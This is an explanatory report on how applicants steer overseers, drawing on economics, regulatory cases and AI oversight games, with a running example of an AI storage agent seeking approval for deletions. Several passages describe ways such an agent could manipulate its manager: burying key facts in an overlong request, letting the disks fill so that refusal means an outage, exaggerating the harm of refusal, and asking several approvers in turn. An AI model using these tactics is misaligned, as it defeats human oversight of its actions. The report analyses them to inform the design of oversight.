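| Evaluator decides as results arrive | Most | Earliest |

An evaluator who decides as results arrive keeps asking for more research because the applicant pays for it. The applicant foresees this and gives up early, even on some good proposals. If the evaluator instead announces a slightly lower standard at the start, the applicant keeps working for longer. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do at least as well under the announced standard, so an evaluator who can commit to one should do so.

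Whether a fixed standard or a single request works better depends on the resources research takes and the harm delay does. If both are zero, the evaluator can set a standard of certainty and avoid every mistake. A single request would then lead to the same result as Kamenica and Gentzkow's test, with half of the approved deletions unsafe. Once research takes enough resources, Henry and Ottaviani find that the single request is better for the two sides combined, because the applicant abandons fewer good proposals and approvals come sooner. Harmful delay favors the single request for similar reasons.

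That conclusion depends on adding the applicant's gains to the evaluator's. Adding them is reasonable for a drug company, whose profits go to someone, but a company has little reason to value its storage agent's score for its own sake. If only the evaluator's payoff counts, a fixed standard is always at least as good as the single request. Under the single request, the applicant stops as soon as the evaluator is indifferent between approving and refusing, so the evaluator gains nothing from the research. The cost of research still matters if the company pays for the agent's computing time, because endless checks could cost more than the deletions save.

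### Bad decisions despite shared goals

In these models, the applicant gains from some approvals that the overseer would regret. Some problems remain even without that conflict. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI that receive the same payoff but have different information.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. They know whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code was written for the old system or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores -5. Doing nothing scores 0.

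If the AI always asks first, the person can't tell whether the AI's code is old or new. The person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = +1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which can crash the computer. That earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = +1.75 on average. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only when the code matched the system, and the pair would average +2.

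The AI therefore skips some requests because the two can't share what they know. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always leave the decision to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes make it best for the AI to ask less often. These changes never lower the shared payoff.

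*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which an AI does avoidable harm by failing to ask. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the human operator can't see from the floor. The robot can go ahead or ask first. If it asks, the operator can let it proceed or stop it. The robot and the operator receive the same payoff, which averages +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse.

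The operator believes there is a 0.30 chance of a hazard. The expected value of going ahead is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so the operator would let the robot proceed. The operator would prefer to stop it only if the chance of a hazard exceeded 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

Suppose the shelf is in fact about to collapse, and the operator treats requests as routine and learns nothing from receiving one. Asking loses 100 in time and interruption, and the operator would say yes anyway. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the expected loss is 840, which either of them would have accepted a loss of 100 to avoid. Tong gives a software version with the same payoffs, in which a coding agent finds that its proposed change will cause login failures but its non-technical chief executive has no way of knowing.

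The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and the operator stops the robot. The robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety, and puts the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous job at 0.5. With this understanding, the average gain over never asking is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. There is a gain whenever the robot puts the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous job above 100/840, or about 0.12, however rare hazards are.

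If the robot also asked about sound shelves, the operator would learn nothing from a request, and the estimate would stay at 0.30. Likewise, when a coding agent has to ask before most commands, a permission prompt alone doesn't indicate danger, so its wording has to make any danger clear.

Bad approvals can therefore come from weak communication as well as from conflicting aims, and the remedies differ. The robot already shares the operator's goal, so changing its goal wouldn't help. It needs a warning that the operator will recognize as one. The manager who approved 30 unsafe deletions already understood the agent's test perfectly, and needed a better test or a stricter standard rather than a clearer request. Bringing the two sides' aims closer doesn't always improve communication either, since Kamenica and Gentzkow found that it can reduce how much information the sender reveals.

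Experience can correct the operator's mistake. In Tong's example, nine in ten hazardous jobs end with a dropped item or a toppled stack, and jobs with a sound shelf never do, so the operator would soon learn to step in. The robot could also make a request it knows the operator will ignore, so that the operator takes the next one seriously. Tong shows that this can be worthwhile if the robot and the operator value future rounds enough, but leaves open how best to combine these requests with learning from accidents.

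The storage manager would learn much more slowly. If the agent deleted a closed office's only accounts, the manager might not find out until an auditor asked for them, and by then the agent could have used a standing exemption to delete many more batches.

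## How have regulated firms obtained permits and exemptions?

Regulators routinely decide requests from firms that know more about the subject than they do. The firm runs the refinery, designs the aircraft or makes the loans, and officials learn about this work largely from the firm. One of the best-documented examples is a US program that exempts small oil refineries from biofuel rules. Auditors, courts and two government departments have examined its decisions and still disagree about which were right.

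### Small refineries and biofuel

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007, requires refineries to add renewable fuels such as ethanol to the U.S. fuel supply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks compliance through tradable credits, roughly one for each gallon of renewable fuel. A refinery can get credits by blending renewable fuel into its own gasoline and diesel or by buying them from companies with a surplus.

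Until 2011, Congress exempted all small refineries, meaning those that process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Since then, a small refinery that wants an exemption has had to show "disproportionate economic hardship", which the law doesn't define. Large multinational companies own many of these small refineries, according to EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026).

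Congress asked the Energy Department to find out whether the program would cause such hardship. In its first study, in 2009, the department concluded that it would not. It reasoned that every refinery in a competitive market could buy credits on the same terms, so each one's burden would be proportional to its output. According to *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit, Congress objected that the study contained too little input from small refineries, ignored regional differences and didn't project the costs accurately. Congress ordered a second study and told the department to consult the refineries.

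The second study, in 2011, found hardship at 14 refineries by EPA's count and 13 by GAO's. It used the refineries' input to build a scoring system that measured whether compliance burdened a refinery more than its competitors and whether that burden threatened its viability. A refinery had to score above a threshold on both measures. The study also dropped the assumption that every refinery faced the same costs, and assumed instead that a small refinery buying credits could pay more than a large company that obtained them by blending.

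This doesn't show that the refineries misled anyone. The 2009 study had partly assumed its answer, and the refineries were the obvious source of information on their own finances. But the Energy Department didn't collect the same information from a control group of larger refineries. GAO points out that without one, nobody could know whether the hardship at small refineries was disproportionate. The department also never scored five of the study's 16 measures because it lacked good data. Three other measures, including the likelihood that compliance would shut the refinery down, determined half of each recommendation but came with no guidance on how to score them.

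The refineries also hold most of the evidence in individual cases. They submit financial records and claim confidentiality for them, and EPA puts the specific reasons for its decisions in an unpublished appendix. An ethanol producer that loses sales because of an exemption can read EPA's general policy but not the evidence about the refinery. A refinery may notice mistakes that hurt its petition, but outsiders have no similar way to catch mistakes that help it. In August 2026, one refinery that had received a partial exemption questioned whether all of its material had reached the Energy Department. EPA found that some had not, sent it on and had the petition scored again, but the refinery still got only a partial exemption.

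### A moving threshold

For the years 2013 to 2015, EPA granted 23 exemptions and denied 18. In December 2015, Congress changed the threshold by directing the Energy Department to recommend a 50% exemption for any refinery that passed either part of the scoring system. The next year, a Senate committee complained that EPA had turned down refineries because they were still profitable, and told the agency to follow the department's recommendations.

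EPA went further than Congress had asked, and by its decisions for 2018 it was granting full exemptions to refineries for which the Energy Department had recommended only half. For the years 2016 to 2018, it granted 85 exemptions and denied eight. Petitions rose from 20 for 2016 to 42 for 2018, and some refinery and biofuel representatives told GAO they thought the first exemptions had encouraged the later applications. The 31 exemptions granted for 2018 covered more than 13 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, out of 207 billion produced in the country that year.

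Some grants depended on who was in office. The outgoing administration's EPA gave the refiner Sinclair three exemptions the day before President Biden's inauguration in January 2021. According to AgriNews' *Court vacates three refinery exemptions* (2021), the new administration told a federal court that its predecessors had not analyzed the petitions properly, and the court cancelled the exemptions.

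In 2022, EPA denied 105 exemption petitions from 39 refineries, including 31 petitions for 2018 that it had already granted. It reasoned that none of the applicants could suffer hardship from the cost of credits, because each passed the whole cost on to its customers. EPA staff had found in 2015 that refineries generally recover this cost by charging more for fuel, but the agency continued to grant exemptions for several years afterward.

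The reversal formally ended those 31 exemptions, but the refineries kept most of the benefit. They no longer held the credits they would have needed for 2018, and EPA concluded that making them buy replacements would drain the market's reserve. It therefore required them to file reports but not to hand over any more credits.

### The dispute over the denials

GAO's audit, published a few months after the denials, found that neither EPA nor the Energy Department had policies or procedures for deciding petitions. EPA officials said they had at first expected the program to last only a couple of years, and that court decisions and changing priorities had since kept altering how they ran it. EPA wrote a memorandum explaining each decision, but these gave no instructions for future ones. Representatives of 11 refineries told GAO they couldn't work out why their petitions had received the scores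 they did, and GAO's auditors couldn't consistently work it out either.

Delay made the decisions harder to predict. EPA must by law answer a petition within 90 days, but it missed that deadline in 190 of 214 cases. Late decisions could hurt refineries as well as the biofuel industry. One refinery bought credits for 2017 in case EPA refused its petition, then received an exemption ten business days before the credits expired. It told GAO that it lost $16 million on them.

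GAO also criticized EPA's reasoning for the 2022 denials, which assumed without testing that everyone pays the same price for credits. The studies showing that refineries recover their costs covered a few large markets, such as New York and the Gulf Coast, and provided little evidence about the isolated places where some small refineries sell. When GAO analyzed trades between companies of very different sizes, it found that the smaller party paid about 2.4% more when buying the main type of credit and received about 2.4% less when selling it.

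EPA (2023) rejected this criticism in a letter to Congress. It complained that GAO had put the price gap at 39% in its draft, then corrected the figure to 2.4% without changing its recommendation. GAO had also measured size by the number of credits a company traded, so its "small" traders weren't necessarily small refineries. EPA compared small refineries with the 20 largest refiners and found that the small ones paid 0.5% more per credit, or 0.6 cents, which it thought was probably noise. EPA has the better argument on price, since a gap of this size is unlikely to amount to hardship. Its letter is less persuasive on local fuel markets, because equal credit prices don't show that every refinery recovers the cost of its credits.

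In *Sinclair Wyoming Refining Company LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out EPA's denials for all but two refineries, which were ineligible for other reasons. The judges held that hardship means more than the cost of compliance, and that the law requires EPA to consider "other economic factors". The fuel program must be a cause of the hardship, but it doesn't have to be the only one. They also faulted EPA for assuming that refineries could always buy credits at the same time as they sold fuel. The agency had previously taken the opposite view and hadn't explained the change.

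### Grants since 2025

After the ruling, EPA went back to using the Energy Department's scores. A refinery now generally gets a full exemption if it passes both parts of the scoring system and a half exemption if it passes one. In August 2025, EPA decided 175 petitions at once, more than half of which it had denied before (*August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*, 2025). Four in five received some relief. EPA decided smaller batches in November 2025 and on August 3, 2026, followed by 34 petitions for 2025 on August 31, 2026.

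| Decisions | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 study | Pass both parts of the scoring system | 14 refineries qualify |
| For 2013–2015 | Energy Department's advice and EPA's own judgment | 23 granted, 18 denied |
| For 2016–2018, as first decided | Mainly the Energy Department's advice | 85 granted, 8 denied |
| April and June 2022 | Refineries recover their costs, so none suffers hardship | 105 denied |
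| August 2025 | One part earns half, both earn a full exemption | 63 full, 77 partial, 28 denied, 7 ineligible |
| August 31, 2026 | Same as August 2025 | 18 full, 11 partial, 3 denied, 2 ineligible |

The outcome of refineries' petitions for 2019 depended heavily on the test EPA applied. The Energy Department's scores supported at least partial relief in 31 of the 32 cases that GAO counted, but EPA denied all 32 in 2022. In August 2025, EPA decided 29 petitions for the same year and granted all of them, 25 in full, although the refineries' circumstances in 2019 could not have changed in the meantime.

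EPA still doesn't know how much of the cost each refinery recovers. Finding out would require frequent, detailed prices from the refinery and all of its competitors, and much of this information isn't available for the markets where small refineries sell. When the Energy Department judges a refinery's viability, it therefore assumes that the refinery recovers nothing. EPA acknowledges that this "likely overestimates" the cost but considers it appropriate because it can't measure recovery in each market. In 2022, EPA instead assumed that refineries recover the full cost, and it denied every application.

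The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, has challenged both rounds of August 2026 exemptions in court. According to AgWired's *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), the association argues that refineries pass their costs on and that the Energy Department's analysis is flawed. It says the 1.76 billion credits waived on August 31 were the second-highest total in the program's history. The association has a stake in the outcome because exemptions can reduce demand for its members' fuel. But GAO found it unclear how much past exemptions had reduced blending, since exempted refineries may have kept blending or sold their fuel to others who blended it.

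Refineries have also won by making correct legal arguments. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit overturned EPA's denials of several petitions for 2024. EPA had rejected the refineries because they processed too much oil in 2023. ELR's *Alon Refining Krotz Springs, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains that the court found the agency's rule didn't require them to meet the limit in 2023.

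The refineries clearly gained when the government began to rely on information they supplied, but it is much harder to show that they gained unduly. Congress lowered the threshold, the courts rejected the strictest test, and EPA itself chose to turn half exemptions into full ones. Without settled procedures or local price data, each new set of officials was free to adopt a different assumption, and that assumption often mattered more than anything in an individual petition.

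### Too much information

An applicant can also gain influence by giving the overseer too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how firms can dominate the writing of regulations by supplying more material than anyone else can handle. Firms send letters, technical comments and petitions for reconsideration, and they call and meet with the agency throughout the process. The law requires the agency to consider the comments it receives but doesn't require commenters to make them short or clear.

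Wagner, a law professor, calls the result information capture. It works partly by exhausting the agency's staff and partly by driving out other participants. Environmental and consumer groups often can't afford experts to read thousands of technical pages, so they drop out. The agency then loses the people most likely to notice that a claim is weak or that an important point is buried.

This process can overwhelm even officials who are determined to resist it, whereas older accounts of capture depended on winning over the agency's staff. Wagner also argues that it can happen when nobody intends it. Each firm has good reason to put every possible objection on the record, and the firms with the most resources benefit even if none of them is trying to hide information. The storage agent in the running example could overwhelm its manager in the same way. A 300-page request that mentioned the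 closed office's accounts on page 212 would leave out nothing, but the manager would probably not learn about the accounts.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollution. According to the agency's files, industry averaged more than 80 informal contacts per rule before the agency published its proposals, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. During the formal comment period, industry submitted about four-fifths of the comments, and public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules.

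These counts measure access. Many of the contacts may have been answers to EPA's own questions, because the agency can't write a workable limit on emissions from a type of factory without learning from its owners how the factory operates. But the counts show that on a typical rule, almost nobody outside industry and government could challenge those answers while EPA was drafting its proposal. By the time the public could comment, the agency had already made many of the main choices.

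### Pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an existing airliner, and a small group within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots needed before they could fly it. Boeing wanted the FAA to require a short computer course rather than flight simulator sessions, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation, Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training.

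The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without pilot action. The House investigators found that as early as 2013, Boeing employees had discussed how to describe it. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demands for certification and training. The employees proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. This was framing in the strict sense, because both descriptions were defensible and the employees expected the second to bring less scrutiny.

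Boeing first told the FAA's training group that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed maneuvers. Engineers later extended it to much lower speeds, including those shortly after takeoff. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in 2016 and deceived the training group about it. The group removed all mention of MCAS from its final report and required only the computer course. Airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention the software either.

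MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners after a sensor gave it false readings. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. When the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator.

Boeing's admission makes this the clearest of these cases, but responsibility remains disputed. In 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee prosecuted for deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that the company's engineers had withheld information from him and that prosecutors had made him a scapegoat. According to the settlement, other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy about the wider use of MCAS, so the agency had the information even though the officials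 deciding on training did not.

### Banks that measure their own risk

The training decision depended on a few conversations, but banks can influence their regulators through thousands of routine numbers. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that the shareholders absorb the losses if borrowers default. This capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed a bank to calculate how much capital it needed with its own statistical models once its supervisor had approved them. The models estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital for the loan.

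The supervisor approves the model, but the bank produces every estimate that follows. The approval therefore works much like a standing exemption.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to check how accurate banks' risk estimates were. Banks introduced the models in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older rules, which didn't use its estimates. The economists compared the two groups and found that banks using the models systematically understated risk, and that the understatement was larger at banks with more to gain from it. A 2014 version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

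An honest bank could also have underestimated defaults, particularly as the financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect, and a model built on data from calm years would have looked too optimistic. This explanation is less convincing because the 2014 version reports that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the models, even though the models rated those loans as safer. Banks that believed their own estimates would have had little reason to charge more. The higher rates suggest that loan officers knew about risks that the regulatory figures left out, although they don't show who in the bank was responsible or whether anyone set out to deceive the supervisor.

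Large banks gained the most because they could afford to build the models and get them approved. Smaller banks generally stayed under the older rules and lost business to competitors that now needed less capital for the same kind of loan. Rewarding applicants for sophisticated evidence can therefore favor those with the means to produce it, as Wagner also found in how regulations are written.

### Capture or persuasion?

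Critics often call outcomes like these regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. Engstrom objects in *Corralling Capture* that this definition assumes what is hardest to prove, that the regulator moved away from the public interest. A critic has to know what the regulator would have decided otherwise, and almost any policy can be defended as good for the public. An exemption for a rural refinery might protect local jobs and fuel supplies, or only increase the owner's profits.

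Engstrom, a law professor, finds little solid evidence for the traditional theory that small, well-organized industries beat a large, disorganized public. Industries often lose, sometimes badly, and the public has won major protections for consumers and the environment. A newer theory holds that regulators gradually come to think like the firms they regulate, as some observers believe happened with banks before the financial crisis. Engstrom replies that this is hard to tell apart from ordinary debate, because when a regulator agrees with a firm after hearing its case, the firm may have had the better argument.

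Scholars also disagree about whether capture has to be deliberate. Carpenter and Moss, in the introduction to *Preventing Capture* (2014), define it as a shift away from the public interest that results from the industry's intent and action. Wagner's information capture can occur without intent. Undue influence doesn't depend on intent either. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition protects firms from blame for outcomes they didn't seek, but it would also exclude an agency that makes poor decisions because honest firms have overwhelmed it with paperwork.

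Firms' claims to regulators are easier to check when later events provide a benchmark. Researchers can compare a bank's risk estimates with whether its borrowers default or repay. In Boeing's case, investigators could compare what the company knew about MCAS with what it told the training group. Experiments can also provide a benchmark, as researchers showed in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing how some factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid. In the refinery program, however, nobody has measured how much of the cost each small refinery recovers, so researchers can't check the grants or the denials against the hardship they were supposed to reflect.

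Engstrom suggests that researchers may have looked for capture in the wrong place by concentrating on general regulations, which agencies usually have to publish in draft and open to comment. Decisions about individual firms attract less attention, and outsiders often have little notice of them or opportunity to object. Engstrom's example is the Justice Department's choice of which whistleblower lawsuits to join. Even the members of Congress who oversee the department had no overall picture of those choices until Engstrom assembled a large set of cases. Refinery exemptions are also decisions about individual firms. EPA has published how many it granted on August 31, 2026, but it has not released the appendix containing the evidence for each one.

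## How much influence comes from choosing what the overseer is asked?

An applicant with agenda control can influence an overseer without hiding or slanting anything. The overseer can know every fact about a proposal and still approve something far from what they wanted, because refusing would be worse. Economists and political scientists have studied this mainly in votes on public spending, where they can see both the proposal and what would have happened if it had been refused.

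### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a default level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's budget.

The model also works with a single overseer. Suppose the storage agent wants to delete as much as it can of 100 terabytes of old data. The manager has read a full and fair inventory and thinks 50 terabytes should go. The manager considers deleting too much as bad as deleting too little by the same amount. Existing rules already let the agent delete 20 terabytes, so a refusal would leave deletions 30 short of what the manager wants. Deleting 80 would be 30 too much, which is no worse, so the agent proposes 80 and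 the manager agrees. If the existing rules covered 40 terabytes, a refusal would leave deletions only 10 short, and the manager would accept no more than 60.

A default that is worse for the manager gives the proposer more power. For any default d below 50, the manager accepts proposals as high as 100 − d. At that limit, the manager ends up as far from 50 as after a refusal, so the right to refuse gains them nothing. A manager who could write the proposal would choose 50 whatever the default was.

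Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if officials can raise some money without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". In the storage example, letting the agent delete 40 terabytes without approval instead of 20 reduces the total deleted from 80 to 60. The extra freedom helps only while the limit stays below the amount the manager wants deleted. An agent free to delete 70 terabytes without approval would delete 70.

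Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. They also doubted a plan then before Congress to make federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but an agency could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money for a program that legislators wanted to keep.

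Officials in this model can't change the default, but an agent sometimes can. If the storage agent waits until the disks are nearly full, refusing its request would cause an outage, so the manager will accept a much larger deletion than if the agent had asked earlier. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate submitted a project late to leave less time for checking, but the storage agent's manager would have to agree even after checking everything.

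### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model on school districts in Oregon. A district could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, but needed the voters' approval to raise more. The amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. The bases varied widely, so the default amounts did too, and no current official could change them. In many districts the default was too low to keep the schools open.

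Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed 1971 budget votes in 111 of these districts. After allowing for differences in income, tax burden and family size, they found that districts whose default was just too low to run the schools proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above that point. The estimate is imprecise, with a two-standard-error range of about 4% to 26%. Voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously, since some Oregon districts had shut their schools for several months after failed votes.

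Voters also misjudged the default. They acted as if the state's grants to their schools, about $229 per student on average, didn't exist, so they expected a rejection to leave the schools with less money than it really would. Ladha and colleagues estimated that schools needed a default of at least $211 per student to operate. If voters had counted the grants, they would have believed that the grants alone could keep the schools running in nearly every district. An agent could gain in the same way by exaggerating the harm from a refusal, because the manager would then accept as much as if the default were really that bad.

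The model predicted that officials who can try again would start high and lower their request after each defeat, but most of these officials cut little or nothing. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2%. All 42 had a budget approved by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suspected that later votes drew more supporters as closure came nearer, so officials may have succeeded by asking again, without conceding anything.

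The most direct evidence comes from a rule change in Oregon, which from 1987 to 1990 set the default at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

Not every official pushed for as much spending as the rules allowed. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed spending closer to what the middle voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that between 1981 and 1986, large Oregon districts used low defaults to obtain more spending than voters wanted. A bad default lets an applicant get more than the overseer wants to grant, and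 how far the applicant uses this depends on how much its aims differ from the overseer's.

### A flying club and other committees

When several people decide together, the order and grouping of the questions can change the result even if the default is harmless. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a large flying club they both belonged to, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the members were to choose among these by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They divided the choice into a series of votes designed to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

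As a simplified example, suppose 40 of a club's 100 members want a large fleet, 35 want a small one and 25 want a medium one, and everyone else's second choice is medium. In head-to-head votes, medium would beat large by 60 to 40 and small by 65 to 35. If the first question is "large or not?", the members reject large and then choose medium. If the first question is instead "medium, or something else?", and each member votes for the side that includes their favorite, medium loses by 75 to 25. The club then has to choose between large and small, even though a majority prefers medium to each of them.

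One meeting can't show what the club would have done under another agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory committees and paid each member according to which option won. Groups with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas, mostly the ones the agendas were designed to produce. Plott and Levine wrote that the limits of agenda influence and the exact principles behind it were still unknown.

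*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that looking ahead may not protect members from a proposer who can adapt each proposal to the last vote. In the paper's example, a proposer wants option A, the default is D, and three voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
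| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

The proposer offers C, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to D. The proposer then offers B, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to C, and finally A, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to B. The group ends with A, although all three voters would rather have kept D.

Voters who foresee this also end up with A, but for a different reason. If they reject C in the first round, the proposer can use the remaining two rounds to get from D to B. So the first vote effectively decides whether they end with A or B, and voters 1 and 3 prefer A.

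This sequence depends on majority voting, so it wouldn't work on a single manager who ranks the options consistently. It also wouldn't work if each voter had a veto, because voter 1 would have used it to keep D. The sequence depends on a deadline too. Earlier research found that a proposer has much less power when the group can reopen the question indefinitely.

People may not notice that someone has steered them. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob studied a designer who influences a group's choice through its subcommittees, their chairs and their voting rules. In their experiments, the designer could manipulate decisions to suit their own preferences, and participants thought the process was fair. An agent that can pick its approver has a related advantage. If any one of three managers can grant an exemption and each independently agrees one time in five, an agent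 that asks them in turn will succeed almost half the time.

### Deciding in advance what to allow

An overseer can respond to agenda control by limiting which proposals the applicant may carry out. Competition authorities face this choice when firms want to merge, because a firm may have several possible partners but the authority sees only the merger the firm proposes.

| | Gain to the firm | Gain to consumers | Total |
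|---|---|---|---|
| Merger 1 | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Merger 2 | +5 | +3 | +8 |

An authority that wants the highest total might allow any merger whose total is positive. The firm would then propose merger 1, which it prefers, and the total would be 6. If the authority instead requires that consumers don't lose, the firm has to propose merger 2, and the total rises to 8 even though the stricter rule doesn't count the firm's gains. But if only merger 1 is available, the stricter rule blocks it and the gain of 6 is lost. If merger 1 is always possible and merger 2 is possible with probability q, the stricter rule produces an average total of 8q, which exceeds 6 only when q is above 0.75.

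*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) works out the best permission set for problems of this kind. Each project gives the applicant a gain u and the overseer a separate gain v. The overseer values a project at v + αu, where α is the weight they give to the applicant's interests. A merger authority that cares about total gain has an α of 1. The storage manager has an α of 0, because the agent's score is worth nothing to the company in itself. The overseer can check u and v for the project the applicant picks, but doesn't know what other projects were available.

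Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best permission set follows a threshold rule, which allows a project only if v is at least r(u). An overseer who ignored the applicant's choice among projects would set the threshold at −αu and allow every worthwhile project. They show that the best threshold is higher than −αu whenever the applicant gains from the project and sometimes has more than one to choose from. The gap widens as u increases.

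A good rule therefore forbids some projects that would benefit the overseer. The overseer loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is only just worthwhile, and the applicant may then turn to its next choice among the permitted projects, which is likely to be worth more to the overseer. Raising the threshold matters most for the projects the applicant likes best, because the applicant would choose them over the most alternatives.

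Their equation has a simple solution in some cases. Suppose each of the storage agent's projects is worth from 0 to 1 to the agent and from −1 to 1 to the manager, with all values equally likely and the two values unrelated. If the number of projects available varies at random around an average of m, the best threshold is mu/(4 + mu).

| Average number of projects | Minimum value to the manager if the agent gains 0.5 | Minimum value to the manager if the agent gains 1 |
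|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With four projects on average, the manager should refuse a deletion worth 0.4 to the company if the agent gains 1 from it, but allow it if the agent gains only 0.5. The threshold for allowing a deletion also rises with the number of projects. By this reasoning, an AI agent that can generate dozens of plans in a minute should have narrower permissions than an employee who can think of two.

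As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer has a reason to be more lenient when the applicant has to work to find projects. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best set of permitted projects may then include some harmful ones.

For the threshold rule to work, the overseer must be able to verify what the chosen project is worth, and a manager who knows the backups only through the agent's summary can't. The overseer must also keep to the rule, even though approving a deletion worth 0.4 looks better than doing nothing once the agent has proposed it. An agent that expects the manager to give in has no reason to propose anything else.

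### Asking for several proposals

The overseer could also ask the applicant for a list and choose from it. This fails if the overseer always picks their own favorite, because the applicant will then list only the project it prefers. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) derive a similar prediction in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*. Oregon officials could for a time put two budgets on the same ballot, but the theory predicts that they would offer only one.

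Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, looked for a procedure that gives the applicant a reason to submit an honest list. Their overseer knows nothing about how likely different projects are and wants to minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the value of the best available project and the value the overseer can expect from the procedure.

If the applicant may propose only one project, the best procedure is for the overseer to approve it for certain when it is valuable enough to the overseer. Otherwise, the overseer approves it with a probability that is lower the more the applicant would gain. These random refusals sometimes block a worthwhile project, but they discourage the applicant from hiding one that is better for the overseer.

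When the agent lists more plans, less value is lost to refusals. Suppose the storage agent's favorite plan is worth 10 to the agent and 2 to the manager, who would approve it half of the time if the agent proposed nothing else. The agent could then expect 5 and the manager 1. Another plan is worth 4 to the agent and 8 to the manager. If the agent lists both, the manager can choose the agent's favorite with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 5/6. The agent still expects 5, so listing the second plan loses it nothing. The manager now expects 7, because turning down the agent's favorite now leads to a good plan instead of no plan.

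Guo and Shmaya prove that allowing more than two proposals doesn't reduce the worst-case regret any further. The applicant names the project it would have proposed alone and adds the overseer's favorite. But the overseer must sometimes choose the applicant's favorite over a plan they like better, which many managers would find hard to justify. The overseer must also be free to reject the whole list, because otherwise the applicant would submit only one proposal and the overseer would have to accept it.

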